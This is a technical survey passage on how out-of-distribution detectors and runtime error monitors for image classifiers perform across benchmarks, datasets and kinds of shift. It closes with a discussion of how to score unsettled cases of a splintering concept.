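Early tests of OOD detectors often used only two datasets. The detector learned to tell ordinary images from one set of outliers, and researchers then measured how well it recognised more outliers from the same set. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, argued that such tests are too optimistic, because a detector can learn the difference between two particular datasets and little else. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets:

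1. Train the underlying model on a source dataset, such as handwritten digits.
2. Use a set of outliers, such as pictures of clothing, to choose the detector's threshold and any other settings.
3. Test the detector on new source images mixed with an equal number of outliers from a different dataset, such as printed letters. Chance is 50%.
4. Repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets and average the accuracies.

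One of the detectors was an ordinary neural network trained to separate source images from outliers. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with two datasets but averaged 68% over the 308 combinations of three datasets.

The more freedom a method had to adapt to the tuning outliers, the more the two-dataset test generally overestimated its performance. ODIN, the best method overall, has only a few settings. It makes a small change to each image, rescales the classifier's outputs and puts a threshold on the highest probability. Even so, its average accuracy stayed below 80% on the larger, more realistic images. Results on easy data could also mislead. Shafaei and colleagues found that comparing each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set worked as well as any other method on tiny pictures of digits and clothing, but was close to chance on larger photographs.

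The 308 combinations come from only seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, so they amount to far fewer than 308 independent tests. They still show that near-perfect accuracy on one set of outliers doesn't guarantee even moderate accuracy on another.

### No consistent winner

A detector's rank among other detectors might be reliable even if its score isn't. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared three standard methods on 16 pairs of ordinary and outlier datasets, without tuning on outliers. It tested ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and the simplest detector, which uses the highest class probability.

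None of the detectors won on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis came closest, beating ODIN on 12 pairs and the simplest detector on 14. But when Tajwar and colleagues cut the training data to a tenth, it beat ODIN on only 3 pairs, probably because it has to estimate how all the features vary together, which takes a lot of data. Tuning the methods' settings on outliers didn't settle the order either, since Mahalanobis then beat ODIN on 11 pairs with the full training data but only 6 with the reduced data.

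They also built two toy datasets to show that these reversals need not come from poor implementation. In each, a straight line perfectly separates two classes of points on a plane. In the first dataset, the outliers lie far from both the line and the ordinary points. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the line, so it is more confident about the outliers than about the ordinary points. The simplest detector therefore has an AUROC of 0, while a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 1. In the second dataset, the outliers lie close to the line, next to a few stray ordinary points. There, the simplest detector has an AUROC of 1 and the distance detector 0.325.

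Tajwar and colleagues concluded that OOD detection is too broad a problem and suggested looking for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. This is sensible when people know which outliers to expect, but splintering detectors are meant for situations where they don't know that in advance.

### One kind of ordinary data, five kinds of shift

In those experiments, the ordinary data changed along with the outliers. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) instead used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the ordinary data throughout and varied only the shift. Its benchmark, BROAD, has five types of shift: new classes, adversarial attacks (small changes computed to fool a classifier), computer-generated images, corruptions such as blur or snow, and photographs containing two known classes.

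The two-class photographs are the closest to splintering. If a classifier has to answer "dog" or "cat" and sees a dog next to a cat, its training hasn't settled which answer is right. The photographs came from a different collection, so a detector might have flagged them for an unrelated difference in style. To check this, Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested the detectors on photographs from the same collection that contained only one of the selected classes. All the detectors were close to chance on these, so their response to the two-class photographs was mainly due to the presence of more than one class.

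The table gives the AUROC of four detectors attached to a vision transformer, a common type of image model. ViM combines the classifier's outputs with a measure of how unusual the internal features are.

| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Generated images | Corruptions | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| ViM | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
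| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

The Mahalanobis detector that uses all layers was excellent at detecting corruptions but much worse than chance on two-class photographs, which it scored as less anomalous than ordinary ones. Testing it only on blur and snow would not have revealed this failure.

Rank correlations across all 17 individual detectors show how well results on one test predict results on another. A correlation of 1 means that two tests put the detectors in the same order, and −1 means that the order is reversed. The correlation between new classes and two-class photographs is about 0.5, but it falls close to zero without the four detectors that did badly on new classes (AUROC below 0.6). A test on new classes would therefore have helped to rule out some bad detectors, but not to choose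 among the rest. The correlation between attacks and two-class photographs is about −0.5, so detectors that were better at catching attacks tended to be worse at catching those photographs. These correlations are rough because several of the detectors are variants of one another.

### From photographs to medical images

Detector rankings also change between fields. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets, grouped around tumour cells, gallbladder operations and brain scans. Detectors that use a network's internal features tended to do better on medical images, while those that use its class probabilities or logits tended to do better on natural photographs. ViM came closest to working on both, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on the medical outliers that most resembled the training data and 0.72 on an ImageNet benchmark.

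The highest-probability detector averaged only 0.53 on the same medical outliers. One reason is that the classifiers were often more confident about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones. For example, when a classifier of surgical instruments labelled something a "grasper", its average probability was 79% on images from the type of operation it was trained on, but 94% on images of robotic instruments from a different operation.

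The best medical detector combined Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network and averaged 0.96. On the tumour data, it was nearly perfect when the cell type, species, scanner and institution all changed, but much worse when only the cell type changed. Gutbrod and colleagues concluded that its success depended heavily on changes in image appearance, which a network's early layers pick up. A hospital that tested the detector on images from elsewhere could easily conclude that it detects unfamiliar tumours, even though it mostly responds to differences in equipment.

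### The 2026 audit

The problem persists in newer models. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on vision-language models. These models convert images and text into comparable lists of numbers, so they can classify an image without training on the task by finding the class name most similar to it.

The main audit used one such model, CLIP, with 17 datasets taking turns as the ordinary data. The seven detectors use different parts of the model's output:

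- MSP and MCM use the highest class probability, with different scaling.
- GL-MCM also looks at patches of the image.
- MaxLogit uses the highest raw similarity.
- Energy adds up the similarities to all the class names, giving more weight to the larger ones.
- Mahalanobis measures distance from the ordinary images.
- NegLabel also compares the image with thousands of unrelated words from WordNet, a lexical database.

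The table shows each detector's FPR95, in percent, on some of the datasets. The bottom two rows cover 16 datasets, leaving out one because its outliers included images derived from the dataset itself.

| Ordinary data | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (photographs) | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
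| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 40 | 16 | 97 | 96 | 0 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. Six of the seven exceeded 95% on at least one, which is worse than random scoring. Choosing the detector that does best on a standard benchmark doesn't avoid this problem. NegLabel was the best detector on ImageNet-1K but the worst on CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis had the best average but accepted 96% of the outliers on ImageNet-1K.

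The best detector can also change with the model. De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with two other vision-language models on 13 datasets or groups of datasets, using the five detectors that need only the image and the class names. In 7 of the 13 cases, the best detector was not the same for all three models. Most of the wins were clear. In 33 of the 39 combinations of model and data, the winner's probability of being the best was above 95%.

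The audit is a somewhat indirect test of transfer between shifts, because it mainly varies the ordinary data and often reuses the same pool of outliers. Some outliers may also belong to a class in the ordinary data. If the ordinary data are drawings of dogs and the outlier is a photograph of a dog, accepting it isn't clearly a mistake. But the failures don't all come from such cases. Five of the seven detectors still exceeded 80% at least once on the ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST tasks, which have their own standard outlier sets.

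### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals by separating two kinds of evidence. Let ℓ_c be the similarity between an image and the name of class c. The level is the highest similarity,

max ℓ_c,

and the sharpness is the gap between the highest similarity and the average,

max ℓ_c − mean ℓ_c.

The level tells us how well the image matches its best class, and the sharpness how far that class stands out from the others. Neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose a model knows three classes and gives these similarities (the numbers are invented):

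| Image | Dog | Cat | Truck | Level | Mean | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Outlier A | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Outlier B | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Outlier A matches everything less well than the ordinary dog does, and by the same amount. MCM can't tell the two apart, because it converts the similarities into probabilities,

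p_c = exp(ℓ_c / T) / Σ exp(ℓ_k / T),

where T is a fixed scaling constant. Subtracting 0.08 from every similarity multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. MaxLogit catches outlier A easily but can't separate outlier B from the dog, since both have a highest similarity of 0.30. Energy, which in practice closely follows the mean, even treats outlier B as more normal than the dog.

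This explains some of the largest reversals in the audit. ImageNet-1K has a thousand varied class names, and an ordinary photograph usually matches one of them much better than the rest, so sharpness is useful and MCM beats MaxLogit (61% against 75%). On the bird dataset, the level separates birds from outliers almost perfectly, and MaxLogit beats MCM by 2% to 23%, presumably because all 200 class names are birds and a bird photograph matches many of them well. Even ordinary satellite images match no class name sharply, so MCM has almost no signal to use.

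NegLabel depends on a third kind of evidence, the coverage of its extra words. Compared with MCM, it lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on MNIST. At least 89.5% of the words it chose for the new data were the same as for ImageNet, so its procedure for choosing words hardly adapted.

The explanation is convincing for these detectors, but a user can't rely on it to choose one. Whether level or sharpness will work better depends on the outliers as well as the ordinary data, and the user doesn't have the outliers yet.

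### What a combined score gains

De la Jara and colleagues therefore propose the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG), which keeps both kinds of evidence and can be added to any of the detectors. It uses 1,000 ordinary images to convert the original detector's score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles, where a low percentile means the image is unusual. The final score is the lowest of the three percentiles. For example, if outlier B is at the 50th percentile for level and the 1st for sharpness, its final score is at most 1, whatever the original detector's score.

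On five standard tasks, CEG lowered the average FPR95 of every detector tested, by 9.3 to 35.9 points. Among the five detectors that use only the image and the class names, the gap between best and worst shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the choice of initial detector mattered much less. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 54.1%, whereas the real CEG lowered it to 30.5%, so the gain didn't come simply from adding more ways to flag an input.

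CEG needs no outliers for fitting, but it was developed on smaller versions of the same five tasks. Applying it to two other vision-language models with all settings fixed was a fairer test. MCM's average FPR95 fell by 14.3 points on one model and 8.6 on the other. This is a case of positive transfer, though 5 of the 10 individual results on the new models got worse.

A wider check covered three detectors, nine versions of the models and the five tasks, giving 135 results. CEG made 55 of them worse, in one case by 16 points. A milder version limited the worst loss to about 1 point but cut the average gain from 5.7 points to 1.5. De la Jara and colleagues chose its strength after seeing the earlier failures.

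CEG also can't help when an outlier looks normal in all three ways. When the ordinary data were photographs of everyday objects and the outliers were wildlife photographs, even the milder version made MCM slightly worse on all three models.

### Setting the threshold for an unknown threat

Using a detector also requires choosing a threshold, and a good AUROC or FPR95 doesn't determine where to set it. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied how to choose a threshold when the coming shift is unknown. They tested 24 monitors, one for each combination of three image datasets, two neural networks and four detection methods. The task was out-of-model-scope detection, in which a monitor should reject the classifier's wrong answers and accept its right ones.

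Each monitor faced nine threats: three sets of new classes, three changes to the image (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three adversarial attacks. For each threat in turn, they chose the threshold using one of four tuning sets:

- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the threat in question
- ordinary images and the other eight threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

They then tested the monitor on new ordinary images together with separate images of the threat.

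They also compared two ways of choosing the threshold. One maximises the g-mean, √(recall × specificity), where recall is the share of wrong answers rejected and specificity is the share of right answers accepted. The other maximises F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of rejections that are correct. The F1 method sometimes set the threshold so strictly that the monitor rejected every answer, so they rebalanced the tuning data before maximising F1.

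Knowing the threat helped, and tuning on ordinary images plus that threat gave the best results. But when the tuning set already included the other eight threats, adding that one made no significant difference. Dang and colleagues think the other threats diluted its influence on the threshold.

When the real threat was unknown, adding the eight other threats to the ordinary images used for tuning improved results if the tuning measure was F1, but worsened them if it was the g-mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better version of each approach: ordinary images plus the other threats, tuned with F1, and ordinary images alone, tuned with the g-mean. Ordinary images alone did significantly better on the g-mean, and there was no significant difference on F1. They therefore recommend tuning on ordinary images alone with the g-mean when the threat is unknown. This also beat the common practice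 of accepting 95% of correct predictions, on both measures.

One of their examples shows how much a threshold can matter. The monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance, and the threat is an adversarial attack.

| Images used for tuning (with g-mean) | AUROC | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.848 | 91% | 68% |
| Ordinary and this attack | 0.848 | 88% | 71% |
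| Ordinary and the other eight threats | 0.848 | 61% | 84% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because the scores haven't changed. But with generic threats in the tuning set, the monitor misses 39% of the wrong answers instead of 9%. The generic threats include many images that look very unusual but the classifier still gets right. To avoid rejecting those, the tuning procedure raises the threshold, so the monitor misses more errors from the attack.

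Dang and colleagues picked this example partly because the tuning sets gave such different results, so the size of the difference isn't typical. Their overall comparisons use ranks, which show the approach that tends to do better but not by how much. They also suggest that tuning on threats from a narrower category, closer to the expected one, might generalise better than tuning on a mixture of everything.

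### Predicting accuracy under a shift

*ODP-Bench* offers similar evidence about methods that predict a model's overall accuracy in a new setting without labels from that setting. It compares ten of these methods on 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, a method ranks a set of trained models by predicted accuracy, and the benchmark measures the rank correlation with their true accuracy. It counts a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

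| Shifted data | What changes | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Artificial corruption | 2 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Background, worst group | 1 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Demographics, worst group | 1 |
| iWildCam | Camera | 0 |
| CelebA (faces) | Demographics, worst group | 0 |

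Nearly every method works on the artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR, which are among the datasets that earlier papers used most, but success on them is weak evidence of success on harder datasets. One method predicts accuracy from how often models agree with each other. Its predictions had a correlation with actual accuracy of 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C and −0.64 on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset. A hospital that used this method to choose a tumour classifier would tend to choose one of the worse models.

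Spurious correlations seem to matter more than whether a shift is artificial or real. Artificial shifts weren't always easier, since most methods worked on the real shifts in NICO++ and few on the artificial ones in TinyImageNet-C. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people in the training data are women. Models learn to use sex as a clue and confidently misclassify blond men, so a method that relies on confidence misses the errors. *ODP-Bench* checks this explanation by using single classes of a different dataset as test groups, without a strong spurious correlation. Five of the methods still had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods can therefore cope with small groups, but they struggle when the model has learned the wrong feature, which is also how a splintered concept can go unnoticed.

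### What carries over

Some results carry over, at least partly. The four best methods in *ODP-Bench* were effective on many kinds of shift, though none worked on all of them. In BROAD, the detectors that were better at recognising corrupted or attacked images were also better at catching the errors these changes caused. This is useful for shifts that cause errors, but we can't infer from it how a detector will do on another type of shift.

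Simple methods also do well at catching a classifier's mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) compared common methods across a range of realistic causes of failure, and none outperformed a baseline that uses the classifier's own probabilities. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that no advanced method consistently beat the baseline at spotting errors on familiar types of medical image, where the methods' AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset. But the baseline can fail on unfamiliar images, as it did in Gutbrod and colleagues' tests, where its AUROC was 0.53.

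Theory also supports training detectors on varied outliers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) compares a set of training outliers with a larger set that contains it. Any detector that does well on the larger set should also do well on the smaller one, but the reverse need not hold, so the larger set leaves fewer candidate detectors. The worst of these can't do worse on new data than the worst candidate under the smaller set, so the upper bound on the error stays the same or falls.

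Lowering the bound doesn't mean that a particular detector will improve, or that the bound is low enough to be useful. The argument also holds only if the detector does well on every part of the larger collection. A procedure that maximises an average can do worse on one part to do better on the others, which may be why more variety didn't help Dang and colleagues when they set thresholds. Variety may still be useful for training a detector, even if it is a poor guide for setting the threshold.

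The most practical positive result comes from combining detectors. Guille-Escuret and colleagues modelled how several existing scores vary together on ordinary images that the classifier gets right. The combined detector flags an image when its set of scores is unusual, even if each score is normal by itself. They chose the scores without using outliers. On the vision transformer, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.84 over the five types of shift, compared with 0.78 for the best single detector.

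The combination rarely beat the best specialist detector on any one type of shift, but it performed more steadily across types, which makes it a good choice when the shift is unknown in advance. On two-class photographs, the shift closest to splintering, the result depended on the network. With the vision transformer, the combination scored 0.73 and the best single detector scored 0.72. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, the version of the combination designed for that network scored 0.61, while the highest-probability detector scored 0.68.

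## Does flagging unusual inputs catch the shifts that matter for values?

These comparisons mostly measured how well detectors recognised altered images or images from another dataset. Recognising such images helps detect splintering only if value concepts tend to break down on unusual inputs. Sometimes they do, but an unusual input can be harmless, and a concept can break down on an input that looks normal.

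### Three targets

As with the tumour patches in Camelyon17, a tester can score a detector on whether it flags unusual inputs, wrong answers or unsettled cases. A case is unsettled when people's past use of the concept supports more than one answer.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs step by step and recorded a network's answers. Three of the examples below use their pictures. The runways come from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026).

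| | The concept settles the case | The concept leaves the case open |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | A normal photograph of a frog, which the network calls a ship | A normal view of an airport with two parallel runways, in which the system has to find "the runway" |
| **Unusual input** | A badly overexposed photograph of a cat, which the network still calls a cat | A photograph of a dog so overexposed that people may not agree it still shows a dog |

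The frog is an ordinary image with an obvious label, but the network still gets it wrong. The cat is unusual but causes no trouble. The airport looks like many others in the data, but "the runway" could mean either of two strips. Errors can occur only in the left-hand column, because only those cases have a right answer.

The runway case is mild because the pilot knows where to land and can tell the system. Valentin and colleagues did something similar for the roughly 64% of their images that came from airports with parallel runways. They painted a small square in the corner of each, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. But the owner of the rube sorter may have no answer about vanadium, because they have never thought about metal.

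### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues call the set of inputs that a model gets right its scope. If f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) the correct one, the scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

and a perfect error monitor rejects everything outside it. The scope has a sharp edge wherever a correct answer exists, whereas the edge of the training distribution is vague. As the photographs got brighter, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, and no step along the way obviously marks the point where the images stop being ordinary.

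Guérin and colleagues tested how much OOD detection helps with errors. They paired each of three ordinary image datasets with nine sets of outliers: three of new classes, three of altered images and three of adversarial attacks. They ran each of the 27 pairings on two networks, for 54 tests in total. Because they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector that rejected all the outliers and accepted all the ordinary images.

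Even with new classes, where OOD detection should work best, this perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. All the missed errors were mistakes on ordinary images. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share, and it also rejected many images the network had classified correctly.

The 7% figure depends heavily on the mix of images. A network that is 93.7% accurate makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the network must get wrong, a perfect OOD detector misses 630 of the 10,630 errors, or 6%. If the test adds only 100 such images, the detector misses 630 of 730 errors, or 86%. Where outliers are much rarer than in a benchmark, a perfect OOD detector could miss most errors.

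OOD scores were also a poor guide to choosing an error monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors in pairs, both on recognising outliers and on catching errors, and the two comparisons gave different results. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features seen in training and rejects anything outside them, clearly caught the largest share of errors, but its results on outliers did not indicate that it would. Outside-the-Box needs no threshold, but the other five monitors used thresholds chosen to give the best F1 score, so they would probably do worse in use than in this test.

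A monitor normally learns what is safe from all the training data, including images that the model gets wrong. When the goal is to catch errors, leaving those images out is an easy improvement. With this change, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught an average of 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

### Harmless novelty and familiar mistakes

Groups of unusual inputs often cause no extra errors. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) studied networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. They held back a group of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, trained a network on the rest, and repeated this for different groups, properties and networks. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network was at least as accurate on the held-back group as on familiar materials.

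None of the 15 detectors tested had an average AUROC above 0.531 at recognising the unfamiliar groups. Some of these failures may not matter much, because where the network got worse, detectors based on distance or density did better the more its error grew. But the detectors weren't good at finding bad predictions either. Discarding the predictions they rated most suspicious improved on random discarding by 14% to 37% as much as perfect knowledge of the errors would allow.

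Detectors can also confuse outliers with ordinary images that the model misclassifies, which *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) calls an overlooked limitation of existing methods. Making the model more accurate doesn't reliably improve detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same type of network, each trained differently on ImageNet. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, then got slightly worse. Some training methods that raise accuracy also narrow the range of the network's features and outputs, so ordinary images and outliers overlap more.

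In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, a separate team (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that training a network with CutMix, which pastes pieces of different images together, made it better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers but worse at detecting its own mistakes on ordinary photographs. They propose scoring both the input's familiarity (the OOD score) and the model's confidence, and accepting an answer only if both are high enough. Adding the OOD score helped a lot when the outliers were very different from the ordinary images, but only marginally when they were similar.

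### Runway monitors in 2026

Aviation researchers have started to test these targets side by side. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a team that includes Guérin, attached three monitors to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for.
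- An OOD monitor checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects extreme values.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor draws boxes around the network's internal values for correct detections, much as Outside-the-Box does.

The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The last column of the table follows from the published figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Images wrongly rejected (share of all images) | Share of rejections that were errors |
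|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 20% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 20% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 24% |

About 20% of randomly chosen images would contain an error, so the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor's rejections were barely better than random. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught as many errors with fewer than half the false alarms. All three monitors together caught nearly half the errors, but rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41%.

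The monitors' ranking changed when Dario and colleagues added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. The OOD monitor then caught more errors than the out-of-model-scope monitor on 14 of the 15 combinations of corruption type and strength. On seven of them, however, it rejected at least 98% of all images, so it could hardly miss an error. Under the mildest noise, for example, the network still got 68% of the images right, and the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Under the same noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 12% of the errors. The network was wrong on 25% of the images this monitor rejected, compared with 32% of all images.

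This result doesn't undermine Guérin's advice to score monitors on errors, but a monitor that uses the model's internal values isn't necessarily better at catching them. Dario and colleagues recommend first filtering out clearly abnormal images, then checking the model's internal values on the rest. They also conclude that the false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical use.

Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" differently, to describe inputs for which the network's internal representation lacks the features that its answer should depend on, such as runway edges and threshold markings. They broke the representation down into 512 recurring components and trained a simple detector to classify an image by which components were active. The detector classifies an image as out of scope by default, and each component it uses can only push the result towards "in scope".

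With about 34 components, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.96. But its negative examples were image crops that left out all of the runway's corners, so the test measured whether it could notice a missing runway, not whether it could catch the network's errors. The design could be useful for splintering when familiar features go missing, as with a red cube that is furred instead of smooth. It would be less useful when there are too many candidates, such as a second runway, because the second runway adds more runway features and this detector can't treat any feature as evidence against an image.

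### The oracle test

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would miss many errors, and real ones are far from perfect. Li and colleagues argue that better engineering alone won't fix real detectors, because a classifier's features and confidence measure something other than whether an input belongs to the training distribution. To measure how much of the problem lies in the features, they gave a detector information it would never have in practice.

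Li and colleagues paired each of four image classifiers trained on ImageNet with each of three sets of outliers. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate the features of ordinary images from those of the outliers, and tested it on images it hadn't seen. On the harder outliers, the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly, so a detector that reads the same features would probably struggle too. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear oracle might do better.

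In the next experiment, Li and colleagues gave the Mahalanobis detector some of the information the oracle had. They combined the features of the ordinary images and the outliers, found the directions in which these varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gave the best result on those outliers. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, because it removed irrelevant features that had diluted the useful information.

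The directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from new classes, improved detection on that set but made the detector worse at recognising textures and photographs of plants and animals. A detector's owner therefore can't use this method against a shift that nobody has seen.

In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the ordinary inputs ranks inputs by their distance from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that ranks higher values as more suspicious reaches 0.92, although its model of the ordinary inputs is very poor. If the outliers are centred on −2 instead, the first detector still reaches 0.86, but the second falls to 0.08.

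Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, as intended, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. In their tests, training a model to be uncertain about a large set of outliers also lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on harmlessly altered images, a shift it should have handled.

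Larger models reduce the problem slowly. Even with the largest model tested, which had learned from images across the internet, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary detector did worse. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a more recent set of outliers drawn from ImageNet's own validation images, the best combination of supervised model and detector still wrongly accepted 64.4% of the outliers at the usual threshold.

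### Replies from OOD researchers

Direct replies to Li and colleagues are scarce. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, describes his findings as complementary to theirs. He had tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the outliers, and got an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The score was low because of a mistake in the test: the model and the detector had both seen memos in training. After he removed the memos from the training data and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

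Some apparent failures of OOD detection are therefore failures of the benchmark, but this doesn't seem to explain the wider pattern. Balachandran developed a check for such leaks and ran it on 24 standard pairs of datasets. It flagged one pair, which he attributes to the pair being hard, not to a leak. In 19 settings without leaks, a classifier trained with labelled outliers separated them from in-distribution inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it.

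Yu and colleagues found both of Li's problems in materials science. In some settings, a classifier with access to labelled outliers separated them from normal inputs almost perfectly, while the ordinary detectors failed. In many others, even that classifier performed close to chance.

Researchers haven't agreed on what detectors are for. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and describes a move from detecting new classes to detecting failures. That makes sense for most classifiers, but for splintering it leaves the same problem as WILDS, because identifying failures for a benchmark requires knowing the right answers.

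### Scoring a case without a right answer

In Guérin's definition of scope, Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x, and every input has one. Testers often know the correct answer, even for goals. For example, the designers of the video game CoinRun knew that the agent was supposed to get the coin. But when a concept has splintered, there may be no correct answer. If the tester picks one anyway, a model that follows an equally reasonable interpretation will count as wrong, and a detector that stays silent whenever the model happens to match the tester's choice will count as perfect.

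Existing benchmarks tend to remove ambiguous cases or score them the wrong way. Guérin and colleagues describe an outlier set for ImageNet that kept only images that two annotators both judged to be outliers, which leaves out the doubtful ones. The coloured squares on the runway images removed an ambiguity so that the network could learn its task. ImageNet also contains many ordinary photographs for which people accept several labels. Li and colleagues found that classifiers are much less certain about these, and that confidence-based detectors barely distinguish them from images of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. An OOD benchmark treats a flag on such a photograph as a false alarm. A splintering benchmark might count it as a success if the labels reflect doubt about the concept rather than just several objects in the picture.

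A tester who wants to keep the unsettled cases needs some other way to label them. The tester could list several natural extensions of the concept and measure how much they differ, or ask many people and measure the spread of their answers. The tester could also wait to see whether people later revise the rule because of such cases.

The first two can use the same formula. If a share p_k of the extensions or people gives answer k, then

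spread = 1 − Σ p_k²

is the probability that two random picks, with replacement, give different answers. It is 0 when all agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two answers.

Suppose a hospital system learns the concept "dead" from old records and uses it to decide when to stop treatment. In those records, every dead patient lacked a heartbeat, brain activity and any prospect of responding again, while every living patient had all three. The tester lists each absence as a candidate definition of "dead" and asks 100 people to vote on five new cases. The votes are invented.

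| Case | Spread of the candidate definitions | Spread of human judgements | Later revision of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary death | 0 | 0 (100 say dead) | No |
| Surgery patient on a heart-lung machine, with a stopped heart and an active brain | 0.44 | 0.04 (2 say dead) | Yes |
| Patient on a ventilator, with a heartbeat but no brain activity | 0.44 | 0.50 (50 say dead) | Yes |
| Apparent death, but later technology could repair the brain | 0 | 0.02 (99 say dead) | Yes, once the technology exists |
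| Ordinary death with a badly scanned chart | 0 | 0.48 (60 say dead) | No |

A tester who labels a case as splintered when the spread is above 0.3 will catch the surgery and ventilator patients but miss the patient with the repairable brain, because "beyond repair by any future technology" wasn't on the list of candidate definitions. If the tester had thought only of heartbeats, they would have missed the other two as well. This method also favours detectors that compare candidate concepts, such as ACE. When the detector and the test use the same list, the detector can get a perfect score and still miss every case the tester overlooked.

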